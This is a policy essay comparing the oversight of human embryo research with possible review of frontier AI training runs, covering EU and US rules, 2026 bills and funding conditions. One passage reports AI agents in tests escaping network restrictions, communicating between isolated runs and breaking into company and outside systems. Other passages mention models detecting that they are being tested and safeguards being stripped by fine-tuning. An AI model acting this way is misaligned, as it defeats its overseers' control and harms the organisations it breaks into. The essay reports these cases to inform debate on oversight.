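# Review of frontier AI training runs on the model of embryo research oversight

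## Embryo research, AI training and review before any use exists

Review before training means that someone examines a planned AI training run before it starts and has the power to approve it, attach conditions to it or refuse it. In release review, someone examines a finished model before its developer offers it to users. Much AI policy so far has concentrated on release or on what people do with a model afterwards. Research on human embryos has a longer history of review in advance. From the 1980s onward, legislators and research institutions in several countries decided which embryo experiments could go ahead before those experiments had produced a treatment, and in some cases before anyone knew how to carry them out.

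### Embryos, stem cells and cloning

A human embryo forms when a sperm fertilises an egg. About five days later it is a blastocyst, a hollow ball of roughly 200 cells. In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise the egg in a laboratory dish, then place the embryo in the womb. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978. IVF gave infertile couples a treatment, but it also produced living human embryos outside the body, often more than a couple needed, and researchers could ask to study the rest.

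In February 1997 a team at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that it had cloned a sheep, Dolly, by nuclear transfer. In this technique, scientists replace an egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all of the cell's DNA, with the nucleus of a body cell, then prompt the egg to divide as though a sperm had fertilised it. The resulting embryo has the nuclear genes of the body cell's donor. A human embryo made this way might in principle grow into a cloned child, which almost everyone wanted to forbid. Scientists might also keep the embryo in a dish to supply cells that match a patient's own.

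In 1998, James Thomson and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin grew the first lines of human embryonic stem cells from donated IVF embryos. These cells can multiply indefinitely and turn into any tissue, so researchers hoped to use them to repair damage from Parkinson's disease, diabetes or spinal injury. The usual method of extracting them destroys the embryo. In 2005, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, still put treatments some years away in their *Guidelines for Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*. Reviewers had to weigh the certain destruction of embryos against a benefit that nobody could yet demonstrate.

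Governments and institutions used three main instruments. The first is a funding rider, a clause in a spending law that forbids using the money for a named purpose. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment, which the US Congress has renewed every year since 1996, keeps federal money out of research that creates or destroys human embryos. The second is a licensing authority, which also covers privately funded work. In the United Kingdom, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses and inspects research projects that use human embryos, as it explains in *How we regulate*. The third is a stem cell review committee, an institution's own panel for this kind of work, separate from the board that protects human volunteers. American universities wanted such panels largely because the limits on federal money had also removed federal oversight.

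None of these instruments approves a product. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does that, and it examines a stem cell therapy much as it examines a drug. The National Academies noted in 2005 that FDA rules already bound anyone developing a therapy, while no established regulation dealt specifically with the laboratory work. A product regulator can test an existing product and keep it off the market, whereas a research reviewer has only a plan to assess and can prevent what it proposes from being made.

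Writers on AI more often use drug regulation as their model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes the FDA as a model for gating AI development, with regulators involved at each stage and developers making a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) for release before development begins. That last requirement goes beyond drug law, since a chemist can ordinarily synthesise a new compound without the FDA's permission, which a company first needs when it wants to give the compound to people. Embryo rules do cover the creation of embryos, so on this point they are the closer precedent for reviewing training runs.

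### How a frontier model comes into being

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time. In pre-training, the first stage, a program has the model predict each next fragment of an enormous body of text and other data, and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Developers measure the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic that the chips perform. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills, for instance by reinforcing answers that human raters prefer or solutions that pass an automatic check. Pre-training and post-training together make up the training run. After testing, the company releases the model through a chatbot or programming interface, which it can later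 switch off, or publishes the weights, which it cannot recall.

Someone could say no when the company is about to commit its chips, when engineers save and test a partly trained version during the run, when staff want to start using the model for their own work, or at release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and argues that many of the earlier ones have made it inevitable by then. It adds that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

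### The argument over timing

The simplest reason to intervene before training is that a model can do harm even if no one releases it. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations, points out that a company may build a dangerous model by accident, or on purpose for safety research, and discover the danger only in its own tests. Even if the company then refuses to release the model, a thief can copy the weights from its servers. The think tank's example is Meta's LLaMA model, whose weights leaked onto the internet in 2023, but Meta was already sharing them with approved researchers. The leak shows how fast weights spread once they are out, but it is weaker evidence about the security of a model that a company has not shared with anyone outside.

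A company can also use a model internally long before customers see it. As Rosenbacke and colleagues note, developers increasingly use AI to build AI, and a review that starts only at release misses whatever happens during that period.

Harm during development was a hypothetical worry until 2026. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' account of a report from a United Nations scientific panel, between May and July of that year AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs meant to be kept separate, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its significance only after an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which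 its Claude models had broken into the live systems of real organisations.

These cases are strong evidence against relying on release review alone, because some of the damage came from the testing that a release review depends on. They support review before training less clearly. A reviewer reading OpenAI's plans in advance might have insisted on better isolation, or might have missed the weakness just as OpenAI's engineers did. Binding rules for test environments, with inspections during training, might have been as effective as review beforehand.

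The argument for waiting until release is mostly about evidence. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) stress that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, so the developer may not know what a run will produce. The minimum standards they propose therefore centre on a model that already exists, with risk assessments before deployment, scrutiny by outside experts, and monitoring afterwards. They would consider licensing the deployment of frontier models and "potentially" their development, and class risk assessment before training among practices that were still "nascent". They worry about regulating too much as well as too slowly. A body that refuses training runs based on guesses about what they will produce will sometimes block harmless and useful models, and nobody will be able to tell which refusals were mistaken.

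The Centre for Future Generations replies that release tests are themselves unreliable, because a capable model may detect that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour, and because researchers have stripped a model's safeguards through further training for as little as $200. These points are true but only partly answer the objection, since a reviewer who sees only a plan has even less to go on than one with an imperfect test. The dispute depends on how much a reviewer can learn from a plan and how much harm can occur before release. The events of 2026 raised most people's estimate of that harm, or should have, but they did not make plans more informative.

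### Whom the rules protect

Embryo rules exist chiefly to protect the embryo and public morals. Mary Warnock, the philosopher who chaired the British committee behind the HFEA, held that people wanted some lines that nobody should cross, according to the Progress Educational Trust, a British fertility and genetics charity. AI rules of the kind that Anderljung and colleagues discuss would chiefly protect people who never use the model but might be harmed by a weapon or a cyberattack that it made possible.

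If destroying an embryo is wrong, the wrong has been done by the time the experiment ends, whatever anyone does with the results. The reviewer doesn't need to forecast anything, because the protocol lists how many embryos the scientists will use, for how long and for what purpose. A training run is a very large amount of arithmetic. Leaving aside incidents like those at OpenAI, whether it injures anyone depends on what the model can do once trained, who gets hold of it and what safeguards surround it, and a reviewer would have to predict all of that.

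The two debates also involve different kinds of disagreement. Opponents in the embryo debate could agree on the facts of an experiment and still disagree about what an embryo is owed. Parliament could settle that dispute, for practical purposes, with a rule most people could accept, such as the 14-day limit on growing embryos in the laboratory. In the AI debate, almost everyone wants to avoid catastrophe, but people disagree about how likely it is and which models might cause it. A vote cannot settle those questions of fact, though it can settle how much risk to accept.

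The contrast has exceptions. Embryo reviewers also had to consider egg donors, and the risk that stem cells grown on mouse cells could infect future patients with animal viruses. The closest parallel to the AI problem was the fear, recorded by the National Academies, that nuclear transfer research would lead someone to use the technique to produce a child. That fear concerned a capability that others might later abuse, and an embryo committee had no better means of predicting such abuse than an AI reviewer would have.

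### Who has made the comparison

People were comparing the two fields before the current generation of models existed. In *A machine intelligence commission for the UK*, a paper based on a February 2016 talk, Mulgan drew on human fertilisation and other fields to argue for a public body that could inspect algorithms and influence their development. Two years later, a House of Lords committee included a box on the HFEA in its report *AI in the UK*. Lord Clement-Jones has since said, in a speech included in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), that the committee recommended Warnock's approach and that nobody followed it.

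The fullest treatment is *AI Needs You* (2024) by Verity Harding, a former political adviser who later led policy work at the AI company DeepMind. Harding draws lessons for AI from the 1967 treaty on outer space, British regulation of IVF and the early internet. She admires the Warnock committee for turning a bitter moral dispute into lasting rules. The Morning Star's reviewer points out that IVF stopped being a target of political attacks in Britain but remains one in the United States. Harding also argues that clear rules attracted investment in the life sciences. According to the Progress Educational Trust, Ruth Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, similarly credits its regulatory system with Britain's lead in stem cell research. That may be right, but Britain produced the first IVF baby before it had any of these rules, so some of its lead came first.

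Harding's comparison is about how a democracy settles on rules for a disputed technology, not about who should approve a training run. Her view of the risks gives her little reason to take up that second question. In a podcast interview with Michael Fey of the software company 1Password, which Marshall (2024) wrote up as *Who's responsible for AI?*, she called talk of human extinction very unhelpful and named bias, accountability, security and safety as the more realistic concerns. Many of the people who want review before training are motivated by the fear of extinction.

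Williams, who reviewed the book for Exeter Cathedral (*Book Review*), doubts that we can learn much about a global industry from one country's success, and he worries about the pace. He has a point, since twelve years passed between Louise Brown's birth and the Act of Parliament that created the HFEA.

The comparison returned to British politics in January 2026, when Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative peer and not the Harding who wrote *AI Needs You*, asked the government for a Warnock-style inquiry into advanced AI. In a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), she argued that the state's AI Security Institute studies what models do, and that somebody should ask what they ought to do. She repeated the request later that month. According to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), the minister replied that the institute already looks at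 the science and implications of AI, works with other research institutes and publishes its findings.

Lord Hunt told the Lords, in a debate that Westminster Brief transcribes, that Warnock's committee had helped set a standard for IVF long before science made it possible. In fact, doctors were already offering IVF when the committee first met in 1982. His point does hold for the 14-day limit, since no laboratory could then keep a human embryo alive for that long. The limit is therefore the relevant example for AI, because it was set before the capability existed.

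In the United States, Senators Ted Cruz and Raphael Warnock have proposed a 17-member commission on human dignity and new technologies. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* (2026) likens it to earlier bioethics commissions. The commission would hold hearings and give advice but would have no power to refuse anything.

Proposals that would give someone such a power draw on other precedents or on none. The campaign group ControlAI wants national regulators to license frontier developers so that models are safe before, during and after development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which an international body would classify sensitive AI research as either monitored or prohibited. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older ways of giving someone the power to refuse,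 from the Roman veto to the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, but none from embryo research. Nobody appears to have published a proposal that applies the whole embryo model, with its funding conditions, licences and specialised committees, to AI training runs.

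## What AI rules now require before a training run

The European Union and several American states already treat a large training run as a warning sign, and they impose legal duties on a developer once a model's training compute passes a set threshold. Such duties can apply before training, during it, before the company's own staff use the model, or before customers get it, but most of those now in force apply at the later stages.

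This outcome was not obvious three years ago. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI was then openly advocating licences for powerful models, but the US government later came to oppose even the states' attempts to regulate them. Licensing returned to American politics in 2026, in a rather confused form.

### Notice without permission in Europe

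The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. Companies reserve their chips well in advance, so they usually know before the run begins whether it will pass the threshold. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before they start the main pre-training run.

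The developer can start training as soon as it has estimated its compute and send the notice the following week. It does not have to wait for a reply, whereas a British embryo researcher may not begin without a licence from the HFEA. The notice has to show that the model meets the threshold, so an official can learn from it that the run is large, but very little about what the model will be able to do.

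The Act's heavier duties are to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, spreads this work over the model's life. Within four weeks of the notice, a signatory completes a safety framework, which includes an estimate of when its models will pass the highest level of risk they have reached so far. During development, it runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance, for example after a certain amount of compute. Before release, it sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI.

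Signatories also promise to keep developing, using or selling a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Because that promise covers development, it applies at an earlier stage than anything now in American law. But each company writes and applies its own criteria. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2026, and its strongest power is to restrict a model's sale in Europe or have it withdrawn. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so it is doubtful that it covers a model that a company trains only for its own use.

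### Two American attempts to reach back to training

The United States briefly required companies to report large training runs before they started. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP that they were conducting or planning, how they were protecting the model's weights, and how the model did in safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order gave officials no power to refuse a run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule that would have made the reports routine.

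California's legislature went further in August 2024 with SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have had to secure the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, write a safety protocol, and put senior staff in charge of that protocol. Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and could not have gone ahead if the risk was unreasonable.

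California's SB 1047 would have set conditions for starting a training run, but it would not have created a reviewer to check them or approve the developer's protocol in advance. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the rules. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought a test based on size and cost would miss smaller but dangerous models. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), state legislators then shifted their attention from liability to transparency, partly in response to the controversy over the bill.

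California's next attempt, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It again sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and it counts a company as a frontier developer as soon as it has started training a model of that size. It does not require developers to tell anyone about a run in advance. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which has to cover decisions to release a model and to use it extensively inside the company. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and publish a report on each new model by the time they release it.

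New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The legislature had first voted to forbid releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban and brought the text close to California's law. Illinois has since enacted SB 315. According to the American Enterprise Institute's comparison, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the California, New York and Illinois laws all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

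| Rule | Before training | During training | Before internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Notice to the Commission above 10²⁵ FLOP | Company's own tests at chosen points | Company's own decision that the risks are acceptable (code only) | Risk assessment; report to the AI Office (code) |
| California SB 53 | None | Incident reports | Company's own framework; regular summaries to the state | Public report on the model |
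| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Report of planned runs above 10²⁶ FLOP | Continuing reports | None | Safety test results |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Security, means of shutdown, written protocol | Company follows the protocol | Risk assessment; no use if the risk is unreasonable | Risk assessment; no release if the risk is unreasonable |

### The American dispute of 2026

For months the Trump administration dismissed warnings about AI and national security, and dealt with AI mainly by trying to override state laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the administration's change of approach to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence.

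In early June, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. The order set up federal reviews of new models and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the reviews as voluntary. Ten days later, the administration placed export controls on Anthropic's models. OpenAI then released a model only as a restricted preview. A voluntary accord followed in September.

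Export controls are a licensing system. Sending a controlled item abroad may require the Commerce Department's permission, and American law can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague in California as an export. Within a fortnight, then, the government had disavowed licensing for model releases and turned to export licensing, which can greatly affect who gets to use the models.

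The order made review of frontier models voluntary in the United States, and Congress has passed no licensing law. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, say that a bill requiring approval before every release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. That seems to describe a developer's position better than the law does, because a company that has watched the government put a competitor under export controls has good reason to wait for official approval.

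If this is licensing, though, it applies only to a model's release. Export controls govern who may receive a model or the technology behind it, and a restricted preview offers a model that already exists. Neither gives officials control over the next training run, and neither does the administration's latest step. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor inside a company might well hear about a run before it starts, but that would not give the auditor the power to stop it.

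Senators meanwhile drafted a bill in September that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether a bipartisan bill would appear before the November election.

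### Four proposals for a federal law

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills, and Anthropic had circulated its own draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drew up the FRONTIER Act in July. On December 2, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three that now has formal sponsors from both parties. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

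Hashim and colleagues describe three bills with a common structure. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ most on who does the testing and what the government must show before it can act. Two rely on independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that the government would license to assess developers.

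| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block | What they can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Independent verification organisations, at the very largest developers | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | Development, internal use or deployment, if the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Release of a model without approval |
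| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or external deployment | Secretary of Commerce | Release of an unacceptably dangerous model; emergency halts |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Release or use, if the model poses an imminent risk of mass harm |

The FRONTIER Act would grant the most explicit power over development. *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Trahan's office, describes emergency provisions that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work on a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and the Secretary could renew the final order only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary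 would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A developer that broke an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

It is much less clear that the Secretary could use this power before a run starts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A planned model does not yet meet that definition. Elsewhere the bill refers to a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which suggests that it was also meant to cover unfinished models. A court might therefore allow the Secretary to halt a run partway through. Even then, the Secretary would need evidence of a present or impending catastrophe, which a plan for a training run will seldom provide.

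FRONTIER's everyday duties would start even later. A large developer would have to publish a framework explaining how it decides whether to deploy a model or use it internally, but not how it decides whether to train one. A company that newly qualifies as large would get at least 90 days to publish this framework, and could train a model in the meantime. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, both over three years, would need a verification organisation. That organisation would have continuing access to the company's records and refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours.

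Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties of the same kind. Bullock called the draft before it, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would have restricted states in this way. None of the three bills now overrides stronger state laws. FRONTIER still contains no binding federal safety standards.

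MONITOR comes closest to the HFEA in form, since a developer would need approval before releasing a model. But the company could train the model and discover what it can do before the licensing decision. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), an earlier case for legislation, stressed independent monitors within the companies, who might see trouble sooner than an official waiting for an application.

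SAFE would put government testers inside the companies and hold models to government standards. The testers would test models before both internal and external deployment, so the bill would also cover the internal use that release review misses. Maloy nevertheless presents the bill as a check on finished products. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), she says companies should show they have done their homework before their systems "go into wide use".

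Anthropic's draft is the narrowest. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

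Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) calls the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. That may be because, judging by Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, the draft would in effect leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model. FRONTIER's July text similarly made its emergency orders the only federal means of restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since published principles for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

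### SAFE's power to limit growth

One clause in SAFE could affect a training run before it begins. Hashim and colleagues report that under this clause the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs used to build them. They add that CAISI could require a set level of meaningful human oversight, which would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

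Inputs might include computing power, money or the number of AI agents working on the next model. A reviewer can check a plan against a limit on inputs without predicting what the model will do. Suppose a developer's largest run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and its limit allows the size of a run to triple within a year. A run that year may then use at most 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A plan to use 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would clearly break the limit, just as a proposal to grow embryos for twenty days would clearly break the 14-day rule. It is harder to choose a limit that is related to danger.

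CAISI could instead limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide their computing power, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that companies then move chips from capabilities research to safety work and serving customers. The company in the paper's example uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research. By the paper's rough estimate, capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. A company could still choose any training run that fitted under the cap, so the limit would slow development without anyone examining a particular model.

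A limit on capabilities is harder to apply in advance, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Its capabilities may be partly predictable, however. During pre-training, engineers track a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agreed that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. A regulator could therefore ask for the forecast before the run and compare it with the limit.

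The forecast would miss much of a model's capability because, as Kaplan points out, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns to solve science problems and write code. A company could stay within its limit during pre-training and then make the model far more capable. For a bound on capabilities to hold, CAISI would also need checks throughout post-training.

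Who chooses the bounds also matters. If companies set them and CAISI only enforces them, a company in a hurry will set generous ones. If CAISI can reject a proposed bound, it will have nearly a veto over the scale of future runs, although it would be ruling on a company's rate of growth rather than on each project. The Secretary's emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of SAFE would take effect only after 18 months. If the bill were signed in December 2026, most of its requirements would not apply to companies until the middle of 2028.

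No European or American rule now in force requires review before training. The EU comes closest by requiring a notice, but no one has to make a decision in response. California, New York and Illinois mostly ask developers to describe their own precautions, and the federal government's real leverage in 2026 has been over finished models. MONITOR would turn that leverage into a formal review of model releases. SAFE would extend review to internal use and might limit what companies train, but it would not require them to submit each run for approval.

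## Attaching conditions to public money

The United States has never had a national licensing authority for embryo research. Congress and successive presidents instead decided what research federal money could pay for, and scientists with other funding could carry on. Attaching conditions to funding requires no new criminal offence and few inspectors. Scientists apply for grants before they begin their experiments, so the government can review the proposed work then.

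### A ban that nobody enacted

In 1975 the federal health department adopted a rule that it would fund research on in vitro fertilisation only after an Ethics Advisory Board had considered the proposal. The board concluded in 1979 that such research was ethically acceptable. Its charter expired in 1980, and no health secretary appointed a new board. The rule stayed in force, so the department could not fund any of this research. *Human Embryo Research*, a briefing for Congress (Stith-Coleman 1998), calls the result a de facto ban. The ban lasted until June 1993, when Congress gave the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, the authority to support this work.

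The same thing could happen to a reviewer of AI training runs. If a law forbids a run until an office approves it, a president can stop every large run by leaving the office empty, without having to defend the decision. Drafters could prevent this by letting a run go ahead if the office doesn't respond within sixty days, but then runs would go ahead unreviewed whenever the office was empty.

With its new authority, NIH appointed a panel of 19 scientists, doctors, lawyers and ethicists to advise on what it should fund. Its September 1994 report found some work acceptable, including studies of fertilisation and genetic tests on embryos before implantation, as long as scientists used as few embryos as possible and the donors consented. The panel wanted further review of any project to derive stem cells from embryos fertilised for that purpose, and advised against funding cloning followed by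 transfer to a womb. It asked for a national body to examine every proposal for at least the first three years. The panel favoured federal funding partly because private clinics would otherwise continue the research "without consistent ethical and scientific scrutiny".

The most disputed recommendation was to let scientists fertilise donated eggs purely for research if they could not do an important study any other way. On December 2, 1994, a committee advising NIH's director voted nine to none to accept the whole report. President Clinton rejected this recommendation the same day and told NIH not to pay for creating embryos for research. He left NIH free to fund work on spare embryos from fertility treatment. Officials were still preparing guidelines for that work when Congress stopped them.

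### The two prohibitions

The Dickey-Wicker Amendment is named after two House Republicans, Jay Dickey of Arkansas and Roger Wicker of Mississippi. According to Kearl's *Dickey-Wicker Amendment, 1996*, the House never voted on it separately. A committee had put it into a stopgap spending bill that Congress badly needed after two government shutdowns. The House debated the entire bill for an hour, and Clinton signed it the next day.

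The amendment bars federal funding for two things. The first is "the creation of a human embryo or embryos for research purposes", a ban that turned Clinton's instruction into law. The second is "research in which a human embryo or embryos are destroyed", discarded, or knowingly exposed to more risk than the law allows in research on a fetus in the womb. The second ban went well beyond Clinton's order because it also covered spare embryos.

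For this purpose, an embryo is any organism derived from human eggs, sperm or ordinary body cells by "fertilization, parthenogenesis, cloning, or any other means", unless the rules on human research subjects already protect it. In parthenogenesis, an egg starts to develop without a sperm, a case that Clinton's order had left open. The phrase "any other means" extends the definition to techniques not yet invented. But the term "organism" has no definition of its own, and government lawyers soon used that gap.

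The Dickey-Wicker rider applies only to money in the annual spending law for health, labour and education. Congress has renewed it for thirty years with hardly any change to its text, while NIH has changed its stem cell policy repeatedly.

### Deriving cells and using them

James Thomson derived his stem cell lines in 1998 with money from Geron, a biotechnology company, so the rider did not apply to him. It was unclear whether other scientists could use federal grants to study his cells. In January 1999 Harriet Rabb, the health department's chief lawyer, advised that they could. She reasoned that the rider concerned embryos, and that a stem cell isn't an embryo because it cannot develop into a human being.

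Her opinion separated deriving a stem cell line from research on the cells. Only private or state money could pay for the derivation, but laboratories that had no part in it could then use federal grants to study the cells. NIH published guidelines on this basis in August 2000 but had funded no projects by the time Clinton left office.

President Bush kept Rabb's distinction and added a cutoff date. NIH could fund research only on lines that already existed on August 9, 2001, and officials counted about sixty of them. The embryos behind those lines were already dead, so federal grants would not reward anyone for destroying more. A cutoff date is easy to check, but it also ties scientists to ageing material. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) note in *Growing Stem Cells* that mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, which made them a poor basis for treatments. A scientist who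 used newer lines with private money had to keep that work in a physically separate laboratory. Even so, federal money first reached the field under this policy.

President Obama removed the date in 2009, and NIH replaced it with conditions on how each line was created. A fertility clinic must have created the embryo for reproduction, and it must no longer be needed for that purpose. The donors must have given written consent and received no payment. For later donations, the clinic must also have explained what else the donors could do with the embryo. NIH checks the paperwork and enters approved lines in a public registry.

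The 2009 conditions extended NIH's influence to work it could not legally fund. A private laboratory could still derive a stem cell line in any way state law allowed. But if it wanted federally funded researchers to use the cells, it had to obtain consent in the way NIH required before it used the embryo.

### What counts as "research"

James Sherley and Theresa Deisher worked only with adult stem cells, which scientists can collect without destroying an embryo. In 2009 they sued to stop NIH from funding embryonic stem cell research. The courts let them bring the case because they competed with researchers in that field for the same grants. In August 2010 a federal judge in Washington ruled that they would probably win, and ordered NIH to stop the funding. The D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended the order a few weeks later and cancelled it by two votes to one in *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2011).

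The scientists argued that every project using embryonic stem cells is research in which an embryo is destroyed, because nobody can have the cells unless someone has destroyed an embryo. The majority first replied that Congress wrote "in which" and the present-tense "are", when it could have written "for which" and "were". The judges also thought the text did not settle whether "research" meant a single project or a long process that starts with deriving the cells.

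Under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts at that time had to accept a government agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. The majority found NIH's interpretation at least as sensible as the alternative, which would treat one derivation as recurring in each of perhaps hundreds of later projects, run by other people many years afterwards. They also pointed out that Congress had renewed the rider every year knowing what NIH was funding.

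Judge Karen Henderson dissented and accused her colleagues of "linguistic jujitsu". She argued that research is a systematic inquiry carried out in steps, and that deriving the cells is the first step. She also noted that Congress had banned the "creation" of embryos for research but used the broader word "research" when it addressed their destruction, presumably because it wanted a broader ban. This is a good point about the text, and the majority's best reply was that Congress had renewed the law every year. On Henderson's interpretation, Bush's policy had been illegal too, yet Congress had accepted it for eight years.

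When the case returned to the D.C. Circuit in *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2012), the scientists argued that federal grants increase demand for stem cell lines and so encourage people to destroy more embryos. They may well have been right about demand, but the court replied that the rider forbids only research that itself puts an embryo at risk. A project using existing cells does not do that, even if it gives somebody an incentive to destroy an embryo.

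NIH would have a harder time with such a case today. The Supreme Court has since abandoned the Chevron doctrine and given judges more power to reject an agency's view of the law (Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin, 2024, *After Chevron*). The Court added that it was not reopening cases decided under the old approach, so NIH's victory probably stands. An agency that administered a new spending condition on AI would have no such protection. If the condition did not define where "training" begins and ends, a judge would decide what the term covered.

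### The pause of January 2026

On January 23, 2026, NIH stopped approving new embryonic stem cell lines. Congress had passed no law on the subject and the president had issued no order. NIH (2026) gave falling demand as the reason. It had approved its last line in December 2023, and its spending on embryonic cells had been flat since 2019, while its spending on adult cells reprogrammed to behave like embryonic ones had grown. Researchers may still use the 503 lines already in the registry. NIH gave no date for a decision.

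The pause does little harm for now because NIH receives few applications, but low demand hardly explains why NIH needed a pause, since a handful of applications takes little effort to review. Officials had other motives. In a press release from NIH (2026), the deputy health secretary said that Americans deserved better alternatives to embryonic cells. The day before, according to the *Washington Update* from FASEB, a federation of biological societies, NIH had ended all funding for research that uses fetal tissue from elective abortions. FASEB asked NIH in April to lift the pause (Randolph 2026, *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility*).

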